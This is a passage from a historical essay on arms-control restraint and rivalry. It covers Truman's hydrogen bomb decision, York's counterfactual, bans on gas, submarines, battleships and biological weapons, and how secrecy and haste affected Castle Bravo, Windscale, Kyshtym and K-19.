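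Both groups responded to the fear that the Soviet Union would develop a hydrogen bomb even if the United States did not. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from developing one, and that if they ever used it, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs.

This advice comes close to pure restraint, because the advisers opposed the weapon for its danger even though they believed it would probably work and might have military value. But in the same report they called for more battlefield atomic weapons and for studies of how to produce more bomb material. They also supported the "booster", in which a little fusion makes a fission bomb more efficient. An expanding atomic arsenal made it easier to recommend giving up the Super, because the country would still be well armed.

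Oppenheimer later played down how far the advice had gone. Testifying in 1954 at the hearing that ended his government career, he said the opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that under questioning he conceded that the statement he had signed opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort.

Most of the commissioners agreed with their advisers, but in the memorandum published in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949), they acknowledged that they could not settle the question among themselves. Supporters of the Super argued that the Soviet Union was bound to build one eventually, and that holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

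On 31 January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. According to later accounts, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. If those accounts are right, this is the clearest case in the period of a leader rejecting restraint because of a rival. Truman did not ask how soon the Soviet Union might succeed or what difference it would make.

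The Korean War began in June 1950, after the decision, so it cannot explain it. But the war made the decision harder to reverse and affected some of the people who carried it out. Bethe had opposed developing the weapon, for reasons he gives in the Nuclear Museum's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, but he joined the work after the fighting began.

The extra urgency did not immediately produce a bomb. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) shows that in August 1950 scientists still could not tell whether any such weapon was feasible. The breakthrough came in early 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found an arrangement in which a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of any size.

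In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first full test of a hydrogen bomb while the United States sought an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test such weapons. The government refused, and on 1 November it exploded a device called Mike in the Marshall Islands, with a yield of 10 megatons (equivalent to 10 million tons of TNT).

### York's argument that waiting would have cost little

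Rivalry led the United States to build the hydrogen bomb quickly, but the physicist Herbert York thought that rivalry had not made this necessary. York had been the first director of Livermore, America's second nuclear weapons laboratory. In his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he imagines that Truman had taken the committee's advice and that the Soviet Union had ignored his example.

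In both of York's imagined histories, the United States keeps improving its atomic bombs. As in reality, it has tested a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb by November 1952, and in August 1953 the Soviet Union explodes a bomb that gets part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet bomb yielded a few hundred kilotons, so it would only have matched the American one, but the United States would have detected the fusion and started a crash programme.

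If that programme had taken as long as the real one took after Truman's decision, the first American superbomb would have exploded in about April 1956. York thinks it might have come as early as September 1955, because scientists would have had better computers and the results of the booster tests. His two histories differ on when the Soviet Union catches up.

| First test | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
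|---|---|---|---|
| American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

York considers a Soviet delay more likely because Soviet scientists had learned from Mike that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to how it worked. In the worst case, the Soviet Union might have been about five months ahead. York argues that this would hardly have mattered, since it takes years to go from a first test to a useful number of weapons, and the United States had far more factories. He adds that American atomic bombs would have been enough to deter an attack in the meantime.

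The main reply is that Soviet work was already under way. York accepts that both countries began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950, and that both had studied the problem seriously for some years before. Soviet leaders were therefore not waiting for Truman's decision. This badly weakens the committee's hope of leading by example, but it weakens York's own argument much less, because he assumes that the example would have failed.

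Whether Soviet scientists learned from Mike's fallout matters more for York's dates. Yulii Khariton, who directed the Soviet weapons laboratory, later said that they had learned nothing useful from it. If so, the Soviet Union might have kept closer to its real timetable than York expected had the United States waited, which makes his worst case more likely. A Soviet lead of a few months might have mattered politically even if it had no military importance. The American reaction to the Sputnik satellite in 1957 suggests that a government that had chosen to wait and then come second would have been under great pressure to act rashly.

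York also wrote with knowledge that Truman did not have, since nobody in Washington in January 1950 could have known when the first Soviet fusion bomb would come or that it would be a limited one. But his central point did not depend on hindsight. The committee had argued at the time that the United States had more than 100 atomic bombs and was about to build many more, so it could safely let the Soviet Union go first.

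York is more convincing about the risks of waiting than about its benefits. By his dates, American restraint would have postponed the first superbomb by about three years. He sees a chance that a longer delay would have left the decision to Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms limits than Truman and Stalin had been, but he puts the odds of their stopping the weapon at much less than even. He thinks the chance was worth taking because the risk was so small. Truman's advisers had proposed nearly the same course in 1949, and he rejected it without a careful estimate of the risk.

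## Which weapons bans held when war or rivalry tested them

No agreement bound the Soviet Union when Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb. For several other weapons, governments had agreed on limits before war or rivalry tested them. Some of these limits held and others did not. The main powers of the Second World War did not use gas against one another on the battlefield. But Germany dropped the rules protecting merchant ships from submarines within weeks of going to war, and the United States did so within hours. Japan accepted limits on its battleships for more than a decade and then left the treaty. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons while expanding its programme to build them.

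### Poison gas before 1939

Governments first banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had built one. At a peace conference in The Hague, they agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gas. The agreement, which the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, applied only to wars between its parties and lapsed if any other state joined the fighting. The political scientists Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter.

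On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into French and Algerian trenches. Estimates of the dead range from under 1,000 to 5,000. The survivors fled and left a gap several kilometres wide, but the German army had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Because the gas came from cylinders rather than shells, Germany had arguably kept to the letter of the 1899 Hague declaration against gas projectiles. Germany also argued that chlorine was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery.

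The loophole probably made little difference. Britain released its own chlorine that September, and both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly banned. According to *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994), sceptical German officers had agreed to try gas because they hoped it would break the stalemate in the trenches. Governments had given up nothing by making the promise in 1899, and it failed once gas seemed to offer a way to win.

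After the war, people who wanted more spending on gas accidentally helped revive the ban. Chemical companies in the United States and Britain wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid closure, so both exaggerated the horrors of a future gas war. Opponents of gas were giving the same warnings. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, experts advised governments to treat gas like other weapons and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes instead pushed through a complete ban on its use. That treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated the ban and extended it to "bacteriological" weapons.

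The 1925 Geneva Protocol outlawed the use of gas but not its development or possession. Many states reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first. The United States and Japan signed the protocol but did not ratify it until the 1970s. US Senator David Reed complained that the ban would force Americans to bayonet or blow up "the next savage race" they fought instead of blinding them with gas for an hour.

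Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Japan used gas repeatedly in China between 1937 and 1945, and also spread plague there. One explanation is that neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind. Another, from Price and Tannenwald, is that Europeans saw the ban as a rule for wars between "civilized" states. Italy argued that Ethiopia did not qualify as one.

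### Why the main powers held back in the Second World War

Britain and Germany renewed their promises in 1939, but both expected a gas war and prepared for one. Nazi Germany went on to murder millions of people with gas in its camps, yet it did not use gas against Allied armies. Legro describes several incidents that could have changed this:

- In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło, and several German soldiers died. German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
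- In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their superiors decided there was too little evidence to act on.
- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. By Legro's account about 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from contaminated air and water. The Allies tried to keep the gas secret.
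- At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of gas weapons, and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his opponent that it was an accident, and the German officer believed him.

Legro attributes this calm to military culture, meaning armed forces' beliefs about the right way to fight. The German army relied on fast movement, which gas hindered. British army officers disliked technical weapons and the civilian chemists who came with them, while the Royal Air Force (RAF) preferred explosives and incendiaries. The RAF did believe in bombing enemy cities, and when German aircraft bombed London by mistake in August 1940, Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. Germany had ignored earlier British raids on its own territory.

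Legro tests four theories against seven outcomes in the use of gas, bombing and submarines. Military culture correctly predicts all seven, and none of the other three theories predicts more than three. But Legro decided what each theory predicted, and he left out deterrence because he was studying accidental escalation. Several officers in his examples seem to have feared retaliation. Halder apparently feared starting a gas war. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China because a British response might have led Japan to use gas in India. Legro replies that the British chiefs of staff still rejected the evidence in June 1944, when India was no longer at risk. But Allied troops had just landed in Normandy, where the crowded beaches would have been an excellent target for German gas.

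The deterrence explanation also has problems. Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of retaliation would have prevented the use of gas but not the bombing of cities. They also point out that the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, although it would have been very effective there and they see no threat of retaliation. American soldiers burned some of those troops alive with flamethrowers. Price and Tannenwald argue that a taboo set gas apart from other cruel weapons and discouraged armies from preparing to use it, so the armies' unreadiness was partly a result of the ban.

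The best evidence for a taboo is that the United States did not use gas against Japan, especially as it had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. This evidence is not decisive, because until Germany surrendered in May 1945, using gas in the Pacific might have led to its use in Europe. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, then raised the idea of using gas on the last Japanese defenders, and the war ended less than three months later. In Britain, Winston Churchill dismissed the moral objections to gas when he ordered a study of gas attacks on Germany in July 1944. His chiefs of staff advised against the attacks, and Legro notes that they did not want gas to displace the explosives their bombers were carrying.

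The ban on gas held and limits on bombing did not, probably because gas offered less military advantage. Both sides had masks and protective clothing, which work better against gas than shelters do against bombs. A state that started a gas war would therefore have benefited from surprise only briefly and then faced a lasting nuisance.

Germany had a weapon that might have changed this calculation: tabun, the first nerve agent, which the chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered in December 1936 while looking for insecticides. Nerve agents block an enzyme that muscles need to relax, and they kill by stopping the victim's breathing. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun during the war, and the Allies had nothing like it. But when Hitler asked about gas in 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros reportedly told him that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. A mistaken belief therefore helped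 deter Germany, although the Allies did have large stocks of older gases and could by then bomb most German cities.

Unreadiness also helped keep Germany from using gas. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, writes that Germany could not yet deliver many of its newest agents when the war began and later ran short of raw materials. He also accepts that fear of retaliation significantly influenced the German armed forces. That fear best explains why major powers used gas in Ethiopia and China but not against one another. Military culture helps to explain why they ignored accidents involving gas, and the taboo may have kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon.

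The Geneva Protocol did not slow the development of deadlier gases. After 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all studied the German nerve agents, and in the 1950s British chemists discovered VX, which is deadlier still. The Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* notes that chemical weapons have appeared in almost every decade since the First World War. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argues that the gas attacks in Syria strengthened the taboo against these weapons, because both sides denied responsibility and many governments protested. The taboo may have survived in what governments say, but it did little to protect people in Syria, where the air force used sarin again in 2017, four years after the country joined the modern treaty against chemical weapons.

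### Merchant ships and submarines

The rules for submarines were much more demanding for a navy at war. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the passengers and crew were in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and close to land or another ship. The Swedish legal database lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) describes the 1936 agreement in which the naval powers repeated this rule with no time limit. By July 1938, according to Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament, 11 states had signed and another 37 had joined. Germany was among those that accepted the rule.

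On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British passenger liner *Athenia* without warning, killing 112 people. Hitler had ordered his submarines to follow the rules against such attacks because he hoped to avoid a wider war. Legro blames the sinking on the German submarine service, which had trained its captains to attack trade aggressively and taught them little restraint. British submarine crews had trained mainly to attack warships. That December, the captain of HMS *Salmon* could have torpedoed the German liner *Bremen* safely, but he surfaced to stop it, as the law required, before a German aircraft drove him off.

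Britain armed its merchant ships and ordered them to report any submarine they saw. The lawyer for Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, later argued that these orders made every merchant ship part of the British war effort, and that one shell from such a ship was nearly always fatal to a submarine on the surface. The argument was self-serving, but the difficulty was real, because obeying the rule could get a submarine's crew killed. By October 1939 Germany was largely attacking British merchant ships without restriction, and Britain did the same to German ships from the spring of 1940.

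The United States had entered the First World War chiefly because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning. It adopted the same practice a few hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. According to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the naval officer Joel Holwitt, Admiral Harold Stark told the navy at 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941 to "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare". His commander in Asia had given a similar order more than two hours earlier.

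Neither admiral was acting on impulse. Holland's *Execute Against Japan*, another review of the book, says naval officers had been planning such a campaign while lawyers were still debating the navy's instructions on the laws of war. As early as 1919, a panel of submarine officers had concluded that the fastest way to defeat Japan was to cut off its shipping. The captains, however, had learned to expect restraint. According to Wisecup (2010), in *Execute Against Japan*, many believed the enemy would hunt them down and hold them personally liable if they sank merchant ships without warning.

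Legro's theory, which he tested only on Britain and Germany, has trouble explaining the American order for unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. He writes that the American navy, like the British one, neglected the submarine between the wars, so its culture should have favoured restraint. The military advantage explains the order better. Japan was an island country that depended on imports, and its navy intended its submarines mainly for attacking warships, so the United States had little to fear in return. American submarines eventually sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost.

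The lawyer Fenrick argues in *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper* that a law of war works only if there is "a crude reciprocity and rough equivalence of benefits". The submarine rules did not meet this condition because they favoured Britain and other states with strong surface fleets, which could stop enemy trade without submarines. After the war, the Nuremberg judges found that Dönitz had broken the rules. According to the history website PHDN, they did not count this towards his sentence, partly because the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. The rules are still technically in force.

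### The limits on battleships, 1922–36

The Washington conference also limited weapons building, and the limit worked very well for several years. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (Foreign Office, 1924) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions, the five powers could not start building any for ten years. Navies had six months to make their surplus ships unfit for war and another year to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets.

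Japan accepted a smaller fleet because the Washington Naval Treaty also limited the American one. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought that limit would make the United States less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. He also won a freeze on fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which would make it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. All the governments wanted to save money, so they held back only partly because of the danger.

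According to a U.S. Naval Institute history, the navies scrapped their ships exactly as the treaty required. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide. Governments also had to tell one another when they began building a new ship and how large it would be.

Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on limits for them. In 1930 Japan accepted a compromise that gave it nearly 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in the heavy cruisers that its admirals most wanted. The agreement caused uproar in Japan. A gunman shot the prime minister who had defended it, and opponents of the treaties gradually drove their supporters out of the navy's leadership.

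Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. In his note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Saito rejected the treaty's system of ratios and denied that Japan intended to expand its navy. Japanese delegates walked out of the last naval conference in January 1936. In November 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship with 18-inch guns and nearly twice the tonnage the treaty had allowed.

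Rivalry was an important cause of the collapse. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations, and it now saw a smaller quota as both an insult and a danger. But the U.S. Naval Institute history also faults American and British leaders, who put little effort into saving the limits because they expected to win an arms race. Governments that had cut military spending in the 1920s to promote prosperity also found in the 1930s that building warships could help revive their economies.

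### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

Governments banned biological weapons while rivalry was easing, but the ban still failed. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced their use, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. Officials had concluded that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that an American programme might encourage poorer countries to copy a cheap means of mass killing. The United States could also rely on its nuclear weapons, which Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire it would use to answer a germ attack.

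The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents except for protective or other peaceful purposes, but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet governments had long resisted inspections on their territory, and the United States had little reason to insist on them for a weapon it had already given up.

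After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme, as they had decided to do in 1971. The ban made secrecy more important, and they set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that produced vaccines and medicines but also developed weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

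The clearest sign that the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was an accident on 2 April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. In 1992 the biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city to investigate. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres downwind of the plant, and that livestock had died of anthrax along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would not have spread the disease in the direction of the wind. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

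Many Soviet officials believed that the United States was cheating too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues took a secret American programme for granted. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991 and finding no sign of one, though others in his delegation reported finding evidence. The suspicion had some basis, because a Senate investigation revealed in 1975 that a CIA officer had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI also used double agents to convince Moscow that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme; if so, American intelligence helped to undermine a ban that the United States was keeping.

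It is hard to tell how much the Soviet programme grew because of this belief. The belief also suited the many officials and scientists who owed their careers to the programme. But anyone in Moscow who wanted to stop would have had to argue that the Americans really had stopped, without inspection reports to prove it.

The lack of inspection mattered less in the United States because the government had already decided to stop, and Congress and the press could expose anyone who disobeyed. The Soviet Union had no such checks. Inspectors would not have caught everything, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons, and a small laboratory is easy to disguise. But the Soviet government would have struggled to explain a plant like the one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax a year in wartime.

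### What made a limit last

The outcomes depended heavily on what a state could gain by breaking the limit and what its rival could do in return.

| Limit | Gain from breaking it | Likely response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas between the main powers, 1939–45 | Small against troops with masks | Gas attacks in return | Held |
| Gas in Ethiopia and China | Large against troops without protection | No reply in kind | Broken |
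| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | A chance to starve an enemy of supplies | Similar attacks, but often weaker ones | Broken within weeks or hours |
| Battleship tonnage | A larger fleet and higher status | A building race | Held until Japan left |
| Biological weapons | A secret arsenal that the main rival lacked | None while the secret held | Broken by the Soviet Union from the start |

Limits on use last longest where retaliation is likely and the weapon adds little. There are few cases, however, and a weapon's usefulness is easier to judge after a war than before it. The American decision not to use gas against Japan also suggests that a taboo can matter when retaliation is unlikely. But a taboo was not enough to preserve the submarine rules, even though they had wide support and American submarine captains took them seriously.

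Limits on development are generally weaker than limits on use, because a state can break them without attacking anyone and its rivals may not find out for years. The Washington treaty held better because warships are hard to hide. When Japan wanted larger ones, it had to withdraw openly, with two years' notice. The Soviet Union could remain a party to the biological weapons treaty while secretly violating it.

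Inspection can make up for some of this difference. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans developing and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and it has inspectors. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, including tens of thousands of tonnes in the United States and Russia. In 2018, however, Russian agents poisoned a former spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Inspectors can confirm the destruction of a large arsenal much more easily than they can find a small quantity that a government has hidden.

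## How secrecy and haste weaken safety inside rival programmes

The Soviet government hid its anthrax plant at Sverdlovsk because the plant broke a treaty. Governments also hide weapons plants that break no treaty, since they don't want a rival to learn how much they can make or how well their weapons work. This secrecy may make accidents more likely.

Rivalry can give a weapons programme a deadline and a reason to keep secrets. Secrecy shuts out people who might notice a fault, such as outside scientists and regulators, and prevents staff at one plant from hearing about accidents at another. Stopping to test could mean missing the deadline, so managers move people and money towards output.

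The race models leave most of this out, because each state in them knows how much risk it is taking. A government that never hears bad news from its own engineers may be running a far higher risk than it would choose.

Almost any programme looks rushed after an accident. The best evidence that haste or secrecy weakened safety is therefore a record from the time showing that someone gave up a precaution to meet a deadline or keep a secret. The amount of such evidence varies across four Cold War accidents.

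### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They expected the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as almost inert. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, which made much more tritium than they had planned.

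Fallout drifted over Rongelap and other inhabited atolls, and over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. American forces did not evacuate Rongelap until two days later, when many islanders already had radiation sickness. Some later developed thyroid tumours. All 23 fishermen fell ill, and one died that September.

The lithium mistake looks like an ordinary error in new physics. The United States was in a hurry, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb with lithium fuel the previous August, but there is little sign that the designers skipped a measurement to save time. The decision to fire is harder to excuse. At a briefing around midnight, commanders heard that the winds were becoming less favourable, and they went ahead. The United States had evacuated Rongelap's people before much smaller tests in 1946 but did not do so in 1954, although even the expected 6 megatons would have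 produced dangerous fallout.

The Atomic Energy Commission at first called Bravo a routine test and said the evacuees were well. Outside scientists learned more from the ash on the fishing boat. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, used Japanese measurements to work out that most of the energy had come from uranium fission, which explained why the fallout was so heavy. Without the boat, this scrutiny might have come much later.

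### The Windscale fire, 1957

Bravo also helped set the deadline that contributed to the next accident. The power of the American bombs surprised even their designers, according to the London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, and Winston Churchill's government decided in 1954 that Britain needed a hydrogen bomb. Public anger about fallout then led to talks on a test ban in 1955. A ban would have stopped Britain from showing that it had such a bomb, so the prospect of one gave British scientists a reason to rush.

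The two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for British bombs. Each was a large block of graphite with uranium fuel in horizontal channels, cooled by air blown through it. Neutrons from the fuel knock carbon atoms in the graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy that can escape suddenly as heat. To release this energy safely, the operators periodically shut a reactor down, then ran it briefly to warm the graphite.

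The operators began the procedure on Reactor No. 1 in early October 1957 and applied a second burst on 8 October, while parts of the core were still getting hotter. Two days later they found uranium burning in the core. Carbon dioxide failed to put out the fire, so they used water, knowing that it might cause an explosion.

The official inquiry, under William Penney, concluded that the second heating was too soon and too rapid. It thought a can of uranium had most likely burst and caught fire, but it could not rule out as the cause a lithium-magnesium cartridge, which was in the reactor to make tritium for the hydrogen bomb. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the historian Lorna Arnold, who studied the papers decades later, also found the precise cause unclear.

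The evidence that the hydrogen bomb programme caused the fire is therefore weaker than often claimed. Later accounts describe managers dismissing staff warnings that the new cartridges were flammable, but nobody knows whether a cartridge started the fire. There is clearer evidence of haste in the earlier atomic bomb programme. In August and September 1950, workers trimmed a million cooling fins by hand in three weeks to get the first reactor running, according to Arnold's history, quoted in Lowry (2017). After both reactors heated up unexpectedly in 1952, the operators adopted the heating procedure instead of closing them, which would have delayed the weapons programme by up to four years.

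By 1957 the operators at Windscale had heated the reactor's graphite several times to release its stored energy, but the reactor still had too few instruments for this procedure. Their written guidance was a memo of fewer than a hundred words. *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998) reports that Arnold called the fire "an accident waiting to happen". Arnold was judging with hindsight, but the shortage of instruments and the brevity of the memo were facts at the time.

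Britain's hurried programme still accepted one expensive precaution at its Windscale reactors because a senior person insisted on it. While the reactors were under construction, a young physicist, Terence Price, worried that burning fuel could send radioactive dust up the chimneys. The chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly. John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research laboratory, ordered filters anyway after hearing of uranium particles near an American reactor. The chimneys were already partly built, so the filters had to go at the top, and engineers called them "Cockcroft's follies". The American particles turned out to have come from a different plant, but the filters caught much of the radioactive dust released when a Windscale reactor caught fire in 1957.

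Radioactive iodine still escaped, and officials banned milk from an area that grew to about 500 square kilometres. Calculations suggest that the fire may eventually have caused around 100 fatal cancers, though studies of the population have not found an increase.

Secrecy did more damage after the fire than before it. Penney led the weapons laboratory that received Windscale's plutonium, so the inquiry was hardly independent, but his report was frank about technical and organisational failings. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld it even from Christopher Hinton, who had overseen the building of Windscale and now ran an electricity industry that was acquiring nuclear power stations. Macmillan published a shorter account that partly blamed the operators. He was worried about public confidence, but also about American opponents of a new nuclear partnership with Britain, so he was hiding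 the report partly from an ally whose help Britain wanted in the Cold War. The government still learned from the fire and set up a nuclear safety inspectorate within about three years.

### The Kyshtym explosion, 1957

Eleven days before anyone noticed the fire at Windscale, a waste tank exploded at Mayak, the Soviet Union's main plutonium plant, in the Ural Mountains. The tank held hot liquid waste that needed constant cooling. The cooling failed, and faulty instruments gave the staff no clear warning. The water boiled away, leaving dry nitrate and acetate salts that exploded with the force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT.

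*The 1957 Kyshtym disaster* (Naseer, 2023) estimates that the contamination affected about 20,000 square kilometres, home to some 270,000 people. The authorities eventually moved about 10,000 of them, often without saying why. Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths. The disaster is named after the town of Kyshtym because the closed city around the plant did not appear on maps.

There is good evidence that Mayak put plutonium production ahead of safety in its early years. From 1949 it poured liquid waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. But by the time a waste tank exploded in 1957, the Soviet Union had been making bombs for eight years, and it is hard to connect the failed cooling system to any particular deadline. The explosion is better evidence of the effects of secrecy, because nobody outside the nuclear programme could ask how Mayak was storing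 its waste. Villagers beside the Techa could not object to the dumping either, because they had not heard of the danger.

The Soviet government did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989, a year after Britain released the Penney report, according to IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had described it in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The CIA had received reports of an accident years earlier but had not published them.

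This silence also mattered in the United States. The Hanford plutonium works in Washington State also stored nitrate waste in tanks, some of it mixed with organic chemicals that could act as fuel, so its engineers could have used a full account of Kyshtym. Congress ordered closer monitoring of the riskiest tanks in 1990, about three decades after the accident, once the danger of a similar explosion had become a public issue.

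### The submarine K-19, 1961

The Soviet submarine K-19 is the clearest example of haste. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union was trying to catch up with American nuclear submarines, and K-19 was its first to carry ballistic missiles. Ten civilian workers and a sailor died in accidents before it entered service. On a test dive, water flooded into the reactor compartment because the shipyard had left out a gasket. Many naval officers thought the new submarines unfit for combat but feared punishment if they tried to stop them from sailing.

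On 4 July 1961 one of K-19's two reactors lost its cooling water in the North Atlantic. The design included a backup cooling system, but the shipyard had not installed it. Crew members went into the reactor compartment and welded a replacement from a water pipe and an air valve. It worked, but eight men died of radiation sickness within about three weeks, and roughly 14 more of the crew died within two years.

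According to the official explanation, the leak came from a tiny crack made when a drop of hot metal fell on an uncovered pipe during construction. A retired admiral, Nikolai Mormul, blamed a test on shore in which workers forgot a pressure gauge and put the pipes under twice the permitted pressure. Either mistake could happen in an unhurried shipyard, but the lack of a backup system is harder to explain without the rush.

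Secrecy then made the rescue harder. American warships picked up K-19's distress call, but its captain sailed towards a Soviet submarine instead because he was afraid of giving away military secrets. Doctors recorded the survivors' radiation sickness as a nervous disorder.

The American navy was in the same rivalry, which may have encouraged haste there too, but it has had no comparable reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, had unusual power to reject poor work and remove unsuitable officers. The United States was also ahead in nuclear submarines, which made his standards easier to maintain. The navy still lost the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with all 129 people aboard, and it responded with much stricter checks on pipes and hulls.

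### Accidents without a military rival

New technology also fails without pressure from a military rival. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a commercial power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. La Radioactivité's *Windscale accident* notes that the accident has the same rating as the Windscale fire on the international scale of nuclear accidents, although it released far less radioactivity.

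When a valve stuck at Three Mile Island, the operators did not know that the same kind of valve had stuck eighteen months earlier at a power station in Ohio, where the staff had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had written a memo about the danger, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Poor communication within a company had much the same effect as official secrecy.

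The responses to the two accidents differed. A presidential commission published its report on Three Mile Island within seven months, and the nuclear industry soon set up an organisation to share lessons from accidents. The Penney report on the Windscale fire was not published for 31 years. Rivalry may therefore do less to cause a first accident than to stop other people from learning from it.

Secrecy can also spread from weapons to civilian work. Arnold told Barnaby that British nuclear secrecy grew out of the military programme and the fear of spies, and then "became a culture and difficult to change". The Soviet Union had the same problem on a larger scale. The operators of Chernobyl, a civilian power station, had not received a proper account of a related accident near Leningrad in 1975.

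These cases don't show how much rivalry raises the accident rate. They are famous because something went wrong, and many other rushed, secret projects finished without a known disaster. Some of those projects may have had accidents that are still secret.

### How nuclear weapons became safer

American designers made nuclear weapons much safer while the Cold War continued, which counts against the argument that secrecy and haste weaken safety. Most fission bombs surround a plutonium core with ordinary explosives, which must go off at many points at almost the same time to squeeze the core evenly. A fire or plane crash might set them off at a single point. American designers call a weapon "one-point safe" if such an accident has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT.

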